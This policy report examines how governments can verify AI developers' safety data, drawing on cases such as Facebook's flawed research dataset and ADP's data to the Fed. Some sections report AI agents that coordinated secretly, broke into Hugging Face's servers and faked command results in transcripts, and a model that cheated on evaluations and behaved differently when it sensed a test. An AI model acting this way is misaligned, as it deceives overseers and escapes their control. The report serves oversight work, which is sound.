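1. **Data.** The developer supplies a list of all models in regular internal use, with their version numbers, permissions and missing safeguards. It also supplies reports of incidents in which an agent enters or tries to enter an outside system without permission, a sample of its internal agents' transcripts, and a table of customers' use by type of task. Every quarter it tells the institute about new kinds of record.
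2. **Deadlines.** The developer telephones the institute's duty officer within 24 hours of an employee first recording a suspected incident. It sends a written report within 7 days and a full account within 30. The list and the transcripts arrive within 5 working days of the end of each month, and the usage table within 20 working days of the end of each quarter.
3. **Form.** The monthly sample contains 3,000 agent runs chosen at random and 300 chosen from those that the developer's monitors flagged, without personal details. The usage table counts each user once, under their main task. It leaves out groups of fewer than 100 users and adds noise with ε at 0.5.
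4. **Use.** The government may use the data to assess risks, warn victims and publish research. It may not use them in decisions about contracts or export controls. It may not use them to punish the developer, unless the law already required the developer to report them. Nobody may use them to identify a user, except to prevent an immediate danger to life.
5. **Readers.** Up to 20 named employees of the institute may read the records. None of them may have worked for a competitor in the past 12 months. Other agencies receive findings and warnings only. The developer may appoint an overseer who can see every search and suspend one for up to 2 working days while the institute's director reviews it.
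6. **Storage.** The institute deletes transcripts after 180 days and incident reports after 5 years. It may keep counts. If a court or another agency demands the data, it tells the developer within 1 working day, unless the law forbids it.
7. **Publication.** The institute publishes its findings every 6 months. The developer has 10 working days to point out trade secrets and security risks, and the institute then decides what to publish.
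8. **Leaving.** Either side may leave with 180 days' notice, which the institute makes public within 5 working days. All reports continue during that time. Clauses 4, 5 and 6 apply to the data for as long as the institute holds them.

Under the 24-hour rule, OpenAI would have told Australia about the Medicare break-in by 13 August at the latest, four weeks before it did.

The random sample is large enough to reveal fairly common faults. If agents misbehave in one run in 1,000, the chance that 3,000 runs contain no example is 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. Reviewers would have to find rarer faults through the flagged runs and the incident reports. If a person needed 10 minutes to read each random run, the monthly sample would take 500 hours to read, which is the work of about three full-time employees for each developer. CAISI, whose budget is $10 million a year according to ABC News, would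 probably have to use software to read most of the runs first.

The rule about former employees of competitors would also have a downside, because it excludes some of the few people who understand the transcripts. An institute that couldn't fill its posts might shorten the 12-month period or keep these employees away only from transcripts that belong to their old employer's rivals.

A memorandum like Britain's is not legally binding, so it could not hold a developer to the 180-day notice period. The two sides would need either a contract, with a payment or other benefit that the developer loses if it stops reporting early, or a law that makes the notice period compulsory.

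## Checking that the data are complete and true

A binding agreement can make a developer deliver its files on time, but officials still have to check that the files are accurate and complete. Four faults can mislead them. *False data* are records that someone has invented or altered. *Honest error* is a mistake in collecting or processing data, such as a program that drops some of the rows. *Selective disclosure* is supplying true data while leaving out what is unfavourable. A *true record of an unrepresentative test* contains only accurate figures, but the test differed from real use in a way that changed the result.

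| Fault | Example from an AI developer | How it shows itself | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False data | Someone changes three failures in a log to passes | The report disagrees with raw logs or with a victim's records | Trace randomly chosen figures back to the raw logs |
| Honest error | A program counts only the incidents that staff described in English | The gap follows a technical boundary and may even make the company look worse | Compare totals with another source |
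| Selective disclosure | The company runs twelve tests and shares the nine it likes | Serial numbers skip, a measure changes, or a bad week is missing | Compare the files with a list made before anyone knew the results |
| Unrepresentative test | A model does badly at hacking because testers gave it poor tools | The result changes when someone changes the tools, instructions or users | Repeat the test under other conditions and compare it with deployment data |

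Officials rarely know a data holder's motives, but they can check whether its errors tend to favour it. If honest errors were equally likely to help or hurt the company, six in a row would all help it by chance only once in 64 times. Even such a run would not prove dishonesty, because staff tend to check bad results more carefully than good ones, so most of the errors they miss make the company look better.

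### Facebook and Social Science One

Facebook's dealings with outside researchers in 2020 and 2021 show every fault except false data. In 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused data on tens of millions of Facebook users, Facebook agreed to share data with academics who studied elections and democracy. A new body, Social Science One, would choose the researchers. Its founders, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, expected the work to take two months. It took twenty, mostly because Facebook became more cautious about privacy law.

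King and Persily's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* described the dataset that researchers finally got in February 2020. It contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web addresses that people had shared publicly on Facebook. For each address, researchers could see what kinds of people had viewed, clicked or shared it. Facebook added random noise to protect individuals. Social Science One's *Request for Proposals* gave Facebook no right to review the researchers' results before publication.

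In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the US data it had given misinformation researchers left out users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its US users. The company had said the data covered all its US users, according to the New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

*Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) describes how Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, discovered the problem without access to internal records. He compared the research data with a report on Facebook's most widely viewed content, which the company had begun publishing in August, and found that they did not match. Cody Buntain, another researcher in the project, said that richer data would have let them find the error sooner through routine checks. The limits on detail protected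 users but also made the dataset harder to check.

At least 110 researchers had received the data, and dozens of papers relied on it, according to The Washington Post's *Facebook admits it bungled data it shared with social scientists* (2021). Some researchers said they had lost months of work and that doctoral degrees were at risk. Facebook said the damage was smaller and that only about 30 percent of those using the data relied on US figures, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021).

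The error inflated one team's estimate of the share of clicks in the dataset that went to fake news. *Addendum to: Research note* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022) reports that the estimate fell from 10 percent to 7 percent with the missing users restored. But a representative panel run by the research company Nielsen gave only 2.5 percent for Facebook as a whole.

The rest of the gap came from a limit that Facebook had disclosed. To protect privacy, it included only addresses that people had shared publicly at least 100 times, and people are more likely to share fake news publicly than other things they see. When Allen and colleagues applied the same limit to the Nielsen panel, its figure also rose to 7 percent. Of the original gap of 7.5 percentage points, the accidental error explains 3 and the limit explains 4.5, so the unrepresentative sample misled readers more than the error that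 made the news, even though the data in the sample were accurate.

The limit also distorted trends. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* examines 46 countries and finds almost the same rises and falls in all of them, although their politics had little in common. It attributes this mainly to changes in how Facebook ranked posts, which altered how many web addresses reached 100 shares.

Persily called the omission of these users a fundamental breach of Facebook's promises, and one researcher suspected that the company had undermined the work on purpose. An honest mistake seems more likely, because the omission made Facebook look worse than it was, and the company apologised and supplied corrected data.

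Facebook's public report on popular content ranked websites by how many users had seen a link to them at least once. The news organisation The Markup paid a panel of users to share their news feeds automatically, and counted every appearance of a link. By that measure, sensationalist and very conservative sites appeared more often than mainstream news. *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) adds that applying Facebook's measure to the panel's data gave much the same ranking as Facebook's. The company's numbers were therefore probably true, and the report gave a favourable impression because of what the company chose to count.

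Counting users can be reasonable, and the choice alone does not prove that Facebook meant to mislead. But Facebook had also held back an earlier edition of the report, whose most-viewed link was a news story suggesting that a Covid vaccine might have killed a doctor. It released that edition only after The New York Times learned of it.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, now publishes a dated list of changes and corrections to its *Widely Viewed Content Report*, which makes it harder to switch measures unnoticed. But in its terms for a later research dataset, Meta warns of possible errors and does not promise to correct them. ANES (2023), a long-running American election survey, reproduces these terms.

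### Researchers' rights in Europe

King and Persily urged the European Commission to make companies share privacy-protected data with academics. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 partly does this. It requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data, and since 29 October 2025 researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request unpublished data.

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable datasets. In December it issued the first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

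European researchers can now complain to a regulator about a platform that obstructs them, which Social Science One could not do. But the Act covers risks within the EU, so it would not have helped with an error that affected only American users. Even with a right of access, researchers still need a comparison like Giglietto's to detect missing data.

### Looking up known events

Officials can make such comparisons systematically if they have a list of events that a company's log should contain. The list might come from victims' reports, or officials could create the events themselves by using test accounts to send requests that should set off the developer's monitors.

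Suppose 2 percent of these known events are missing from the log, and officials look up 150 of them at random. Each event has a 0.98 chance of being there, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95

If all 150 are present, officials can be fairly confident that less than 2 percent of the events on their list are missing. If only 1 percent were missing, they would need about 300 lookups to have the same 95 percent chance of finding a gap.

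The company must not write the list of events or know which ones officials will look up. The list also has to include events the company might want to hide. Officials can detect a broken logging system by looking up requests from test accounts, but this would not detect an employee who removes embarrassing incidents, because that employee would have no reason to remove the test requests.

### Estimating what nobody has counted

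Officials can also estimate how many incidents a company has left out without having a complete list. They need a second, independent source. Suppose a company reports 60 incidents, an independent channel for victims finds 20, and 12 incidents appear in both. The company has therefore reported 12 of the 20 that victims found, or 60 percent. If those 20 are typical, its 60 reports are also 60 percent of the total:

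total = 60 × 20 / 12 = 100

So about 40 incidents are missing from the company's report. Victims found eight of these, and the other 32 appear in neither source. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark some, release them and see how many they catch again.

Because the overlap is only 12, chance alone means the true total could be anywhere between about 70 and 125. Officials also have to recognise when two reports describe the same incident. If they missed two of the 12 matches, they would estimate the total as 60 × 20 / 10, or 120.

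A more serious problem is that both sources tend to find the same conspicuous incidents. Suppose there are really 200 incidents, of which 40 are conspicuous and 160 are quiet. The company reports 36 of the conspicuous ones and 24 of the quiet ones, which makes 60. Victims find 12 conspicuous and 8 quiet ones, which makes 20. If the company has reported 90 percent of the conspicuous incidents that victims found and 15 percent of the quiet ones, the expected overlap is

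12 × 0.90 + 8 × 0.15 = 12

These are the same three numbers as before, so officials would again estimate a total of 100 incidents, with 40 missing from the company's report. In fact, 140 are missing. The report seems more complete than it is because victims mostly found the incidents that were hardest for the company to overlook. When officials have enough cases, they can reduce this error by estimating conspicuous and quiet incidents separately.

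The estimate will instead be too high if the company mostly detects what its agents do on its own computers while victims see only what happens on theirs, because the overlap will be small. Underestimation is probably the bigger problem for AI incidents, because a break-in that leaves few traces is hard for either side to notice. OpenAI and the Australian government both missed the Medicare intrusion when it happened.

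### The outside review of the Hugging Face incident

On 11 July 2026 an autonomous AI system attacked Hugging Face's servers. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, recounts that Hugging Face reported the attack and that OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had carried it out. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. It then brought in two outside groups: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

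Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they raised doubts about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

OpenAI gave the reviewers about 1.2 million entries from a message board that AI agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. It also let them interview nine of its researchers and supplied roughly $400,000 worth of computing so that AI models could help analyse the records. The reviewers took no payment.

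About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents seemed to be looking more for information about how the test was scored than for the answers.

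The return visits gave the reviewers a much more complete set of transcripts. At first they had about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the reviewers could not tell from them how many agents had read the message board and done nothing wrong. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The reviewers then took 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. A sample of 100 is large enough to support this, because if 5 percent had been missing, about five of the messages would have had no author in the transcripts.

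However, this check compared one set of OpenAI's records with another, and a message missing from the board's records could not have been in the sample. The reviewers also knew that agents had used other channels, although they thought these carried only a small share of the messages. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes Hugging Face's own log of about 17,600 actions. This log is a more independent source, but it covers only what happened on that company's servers.

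Some of the records were false, although nobody at OpenAI seems to have falsified them. Agents had faked the results of commands in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. All the examples the reviewers found were small, obvious tests, but the reviewers could not rule out subtler ones, or that an agent had edited its transcript afterwards.

The reviewers could not read most of the material themselves. Reading 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each (about 750,000 words) would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work, and many of the transcripts were several times longer than that. The reviewers relied mostly on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered about 5 percent of the agents. These copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the copies lied, but were not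 confident that they would have noticed.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The reviewers agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. They could not run the experimental model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

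OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the review's scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. It did remove a passage about how it had trained and used the experimental model.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the review independent, but several commenters on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* disputed that. One argued that OpenAI could refuse to invite the same people after the next incident. The objection is fair, but the report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, so the company does not appear to have used its power to bury the main findings. The report also quotes the agents' reasoning at length, whereas OpenAI's own technical report quotes almost none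 of it, as *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains.

The narrow dates are a more lasting problem, because readers cannot tell whether the week under review was typical. They know about this gap because the reviewers disclosed it, much as NRDC's scientists knew when Soviet officials had sealed their seismometers. METR had already asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst ones (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. European law would not have filled the gap, since its duty to report serious incidents applies only once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging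 Face breach*.

### Three scores from one model

Complete records can still mislead officials who do not know how a test was run. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way, and the estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

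| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though the model and its work were the same in each case. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Each scoring rule measures something different. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. An official worried about break-ins may learn more from the cheating, because a model that gets around the rules of a test has shown a real ability. Leaving the cheating attempts out left METR with no data on several of its long tasks, so that rule is not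 as neutral as it may look.

A developer could quote 11.3 hours to a regulator and 270 hours to investors without stating anything false. Officials should therefore ask for every score with the exact model version, instructions, tools, time allowed, safeguards and rule on cheating. They should also ask for the raw attempts so they can rescore them.

The test set-up can affect a model's behaviour even more than its abilities. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found its models' tendency to break into computer infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. For example, a model that broke into something in one of every 50 test runs might do so in fewer than one in 5,000 under those conditions. Both figures could be accurate, but the lower one would be weak evidence of how the same model behaves when used inside the company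 with other tools and fewer restrictions.

### Models that notice the test

Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being evaluated. METR likewise observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. A developer can therefore supply an accurate, complete record that makes the model look safer than it is.

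More tests of the same kind would not correct this, just as more recordings from distant stations did not correct the seismic bias. Officials need to compare the tests with ordinary work. They could take real tasks from deployment logs, remove personal details and give the tasks to the model again as a test. If the model behaved worse in the original logs than in the test, it may have recognised the test, though changes in its tools could also explain the difference.

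A company can share only the incidents it has noticed, so these are weak evidence about the ones it misses. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed Sol's cheating and concealment and had told METR about them, and it reasoned that more dangerous tendencies would probably come to light too. Two weeks later, agents that included copies of Sol attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned of the breach about a week late, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR acknowledged that checking whether models have learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

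### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised that kind of access. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to taking in outside evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The outside evaluators at Anthropic would have much the same access as its employees.

An evaluator who can search the company's systems could see which models staff use, look at tests that nobody mentioned and follow an incident as it happens, without waiting for someone to choose 285 transcripts. This would help most with selective disclosure. It would help less with records that agents have faked, or with the volume of transcripts, because the evaluator would still have to rely on AI models to read them.

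The value of the pledges will also depend on who pays the evaluators. METR accepts no payment from developers for such reviews, which protects its judgement, but OpenAI provided the computing that made the August review possible. Permanent evaluators would cost far more. If each company paid its own, the evaluators would have the same conflict of interest as financial auditors, whose clients can replace them. A shared fund would weaken this conflict if someone other than the developer chose who got the money. A government could run the fund, or require companies to contribute to it as a condition of public contracts.

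Publication rights matter just as much. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that legally allowed OpenAI to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Embedded evaluators would see many more secrets than METR did, so under the same terms a company could block nearly everything they found. They need at least the right to say publicly when a company has removed something important, as the August reviewers could, and to report urgent dangers directly to a government.

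Both companies have since agreed under the White House Accord to hire external auditors, but these auditors may not do the same job as embedded evaluators. An audit of internal controls checks whether a company follows its own procedures, and the auditor may never read an agent's transcript. The pledges to embed evaluators are also still voluntary, so a company could narrow the access when a finding becomes damaging.

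### Whistleblowers and penalties for lying

An employee who knows that a company has withheld a test can reveal it even when no outsider has thought to ask. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and The Wall Street Journal. She testified to the Senate on 5 October 2021, and the Senate Commerce Committee published the hearing as *Protecting Kids Online* (2023).

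Facebook had told its Oversight Board, which it had created to review content decisions, that its special treatment of prominent users affected "a small number of decisions". But one of the documents showed that the programme covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The board could hardly have discovered this from outside, because it depended on Facebook for the number.

Several channels now exist for employees of AI companies, and they differ in whom they protect.

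| Channel | Who can use it | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reporting that California's SB 53 requires of large developers | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Anonymity and monthly updates | The company investigates itself |
| Reports to authorities under SB 53 | The same staff | Protection from retaliation | Leaves out most engineers, and covers mainly catastrophic risks |
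| The EU AI Office's online tool | Anyone who knows of a breach of the AI Act | Encrypted, anonymous contact with the regulator | Protects little against an American employer |
| The SEC's whistleblower programme | Anyone with evidence that a company misled investors | 10 to 30 percent of what the SEC collects, if penalties exceed $1 million | Useless if investors were not misled |

Employees may also have a lot to lose by speaking out. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, until May 2024, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped this term after journalists reported it, and said it had never enforced it.

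Whistleblower reports cannot replace regular data. Whistleblowers usually see only part of a company and may misunderstand what they see, and nobody can calculate an incident rate from only the cases that someone felt compelled to report. A government can use these reports as the independent channel in the two-source estimate, but employees tend to report the worst incidents, which the company is also most likely to have recorded, so the estimate would be too low.

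Penalties for false statements, by contrast, can change what a company sends in the first place. Under US federal law, a person who knowingly makes a false statement to a government agency about something material to the agency's work can go to prison for up to five years. The law applies to voluntary answers as well as compulsory ones, so it already covers what developers tell CAISI. It does not punish honest mistakes, and omissions are harder to prosecute because prosecutors generally have to show that the company had a duty to disclose. There may be no such duty under a voluntary agreement.

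California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The EU can fine a developer for an incomplete answer as well as a false one, so its rules deal better with selective disclosure.

A government without the EU's powers can partly compensate by asking a named executive to sign the company's list of tests and state that it includes every dangerous-capability test the company has run on the model. Leaving out a bad result would then make the statement false. American company law has used this method since 2002, when Congress required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one.

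A signed statement deters only a company that thinks it might be caught. If the company had to show its technical staff the list of tests it sent to the government, an engineer who had run a test that was missing from the list would notice at once.

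## Staying independent and preparing for the supply to stop

A supplier can stop sending data even if the data has passed every check. In 2025, for example, the payroll company ADP stopped sending employment data to the US Federal Reserve, which sets American interest rates.

### The data the Federal Reserve lost

ADP processes the pay of about a fifth of American private-sector workers. From at least 2018 it gave the Fed anonymised data on their jobs and earnings for free. The data arrived weekly and were about a week old, and the Fed's economists used them to build their own measure of employment. In 2019 the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, called this measure "an independent read on payroll employment that complements the official statistics" (quoted in a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to ADP, published by the Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

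On 28 August 2025 Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, gave a speech arguing for lower interest rates because the job market was weakening. MNI's *US LABOR MARKET* reproduces a footnote in which he mentioned the weekly data and named ADP as the Fed's partner. ADP stopped supplying the data some time afterwards. On 1 October a government shutdown halted most official statistics, including the monthly jobs report from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The September report came out on 20 November, 76 days after the previous one.

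The Fed's rate-setters met during that gap, on 28 and 29 October, without either source. Its economists instead used state unemployment filings, surveys by regional banks and reports from business contacts, according to *The Fed just lost a key data feed on the job market* (Roytburg, 2025). The Fed cut rates by a quarter of a percentage point, as analysts had expected.

Nobody has confirmed why ADP stopped. Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Loss of ADP Labor Statistics Adds to Data Vacuum* (2025) cites a person familiar with the situation for the timing, but says the trigger was unclear. Unnamed sources told The American Prospect, which broke the story, that ADP was unhappy that Waller had disclosed the arrangement. Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* speculates that someone at ADP worried about its relationships with clients. Erica Groshen, a former head of BLS, suggested to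 Roytburg that ADP might have found a fault in its data, had investors who disliked giving the data away, or wanted to avoid seeming to influence the Fed. ADP did not answer questions from any of these outlets.

Disclosure alone is a weak explanation, because Powell had described the arrangement publicly six years earlier and ADP kept supplying the data. Waller, however, used the data to support one side of a heated political argument about interest rates. ADP may have objected to that, but this is also a guess.

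Powell wrote to ADP to ask for the data back but, according to the investment app Longport, did not succeed. In her letter of 27 October, Warren asked ADP to explain itself and to publish as much of its data as possible. Before the end of the month ADP announced a public weekly estimate, now called the NER Pulse. *ADP announces it will release weekly employment data following Warren push*, a press release reposted by InsuranceNewsNet, links the announcement to her letter. But ADP had probably planned the series before she wrote, because a company would struggle to create a national statistic in a few days.

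The public series only partly replaces what the Fed lost. It gives the average weekly change in private employment over four weeks. ADP (2026) published the figure for the week ending 31 January on 17 February, 17 days later. The averaging delays the signal further. If employers went from adding 16,000 jobs a week to adding none, the published figure would fall to 12,000 in the first week and reach zero only in the fourth. The Fed's economists also can't rearrange a published average to answer their own questions, as they could with more detailed data.

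Neither ADP nor the Fed has announced that the original supply has resumed. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a Fed task force has been asking whether official statistics serve the Fed well. Cato is a libertarian think tank that considers those statistics slow and prone to large revisions.

It is hard to say how much the loss mattered. ADP Research's *Private canaries* (2026) describes a paper that combined data from ADP, the investment company Vanguard and the bank JPMorganChase. The paper found that such data helped to predict the official job figures and might have justified an earlier rate cut in the summer of 2025. ADP has an interest in that conclusion. The Fed still had ADP's data for most of that summer, so having the data did not guarantee that it would act on them.

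### Four questions about dependence

A supply of data can fail a government by stopping, or by becoming wrong without anyone noticing. If it stops, the harm depends on how long officials go without the data and what they have to decide in the meantime. Let R be the number of months they need to bring a substitute into use, and N the months of notice they get. The gap is R − N, or zero if the notice is longer. If p is the chance that the supply stops in a given year and c is the cost of each month without it, then

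expected yearly cost = p × (R − N) × c

Suppose p is 10 percent, R is 9 months, N is 1 month and c is $5 million. (These figures are invented.) The expected cost is 0.1 × 8 × $5 million, or $4 million a year. Six months' notice would reduce it to $1.5 million, so the government should be willing to pay up to $2.5 million a year for the extra five months.

In practice, officials will rarely know p. ADP's seven years of reliable supply would have suggested a low figure. They can more easily ask about the other terms, and about errors they might not notice:

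| Question | The Fed and ADP | CAISI and AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a substitute? | Yes, the official jobs report, which is slower | Tests of models already on sale; nothing for internal logs |
| Can officials check the data? | Yes, against official counts, some months later | Test results in part, by repeating the tests; logs hardly at all |
| How fast can the holder withdraw them? | Almost at once | Almost at once |
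| Which decision fails without them? | None completely, but interest-rate decisions are less well informed | Whether to prepare defences before a new model's release |

The Fed depended moderately on ADP in normal times, but this dependence became serious because the Fed's substitute failed within weeks of ADP's withdrawal. The Fed could look at figures from other private suppliers, such as the payroll firm Paychex, the job site Indeed and the data company Revelio Labs. But GlobeSt's *Private job reports take the lead as federal data stalls* (2026) points out that these suppliers sample only their own users or clients, while the official surveys cover more than 600,000 workplaces and are designed to represent the whole economy.

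ADP also relies on government data. Its clients tend to be more resilient and grow faster than employers in general, so ADP Research adjusts its figures to match an official count of jobs, the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages. If Congress cut spending on official statistics because private ones seemed good enough, the private ones would get worse too.

Developers can leave their voluntary agreements with CAISI about as quickly as ADP cut off the Fed, but judged by the other three questions, CAISI depends more on developers than the Fed did on ADP. Without their cooperation, CAISI could test a new model only after its public release, too late to prepare defences in advance.

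### CAISI's money and leadership

A government also becomes more dependent when its own testing body is weak. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of computing to review one week of agents' records. The computing alone for 25 such reviews would use up CAISI's annual budget.

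CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. After the White House pushed out Collin Burns in April, his replacement resigned within a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Voluntary cooperation depends partly on engineers and officials knowing each other, so CAISI probably loses some informal access as well as experience with each departure.

Because CAISI has stopped publishing, outsiders also cannot tell whether it has found nothing alarming, has found something and kept it secret, or has done little work. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

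The centre's new name matters less. On 29 September Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the centre changed its name to match.

The request that CAISI's officials report informally to the White House is more important. Around April, according to a report summarised by CNA, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage CAISI. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three senior CAISI officials due to move to the White House would report to both men.

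Critics fear that the White House could politicise CAISI's decisions, or tone down its findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made.

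This argument has some merit, because a warning is useless if nobody with power reads it. But CAISI could brief the White House every day and still publish its findings on a fixed schedule. Publication has already stopped, and the benefits are so far mostly promises. The administration has given no reason for the halt, which may be unrelated to the White House's growing role.

Developers also have to consider who else in the administration could see their data. In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the FTC and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The FTC is investigating AI developers, and the Pentagon is fighting Anthropic in court. If CAISI's results reached this group,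 a developer could end up having volunteered evidence to its opponents. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps companies defend themselves against hackers, has no visible role in the group.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This is not necessarily an attempt to capture CAISI, because OpenAI has other reasons to want a stronger examiner. It gets free expert help from CAISI's tests, and a trusted federal tester might also weaken the case for stricter state laws. If Congress provided the money, CAISI would owe OpenAI nothing directly. A budget that came to depend on developers' lobbying every year would be more worrying, because CAISI's staff would then have a reason to avoid upsetting developers.

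### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also apply pressure. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That September the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The talks failed, and on 4 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

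*Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax, reports that no American company had publicly received such a designation before. Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars. The company challenged each designation separately, with opposite results so far.

| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
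| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on military information systems | 41 U.S.C. 4713, on supply chain risks in federal procurement |
| First ruling | A judge blocked the designation on 26 March | The appeals court refused to pause it on 8 April |
| Main ruling | In August the judge struck it down for violating Anthropic's right to free speech | On 25 September the appeals court upheld it by 2 to 1 |
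| Latest known step | The August ruling | On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing by the full court |

The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. They also treated the Pentagon's procedural failings as harmless, because following the procedure would not have changed Hegseth's decision. In its petition of 13 October, Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

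Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposes a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, especially since appeals courts rarely grant such rehearings.

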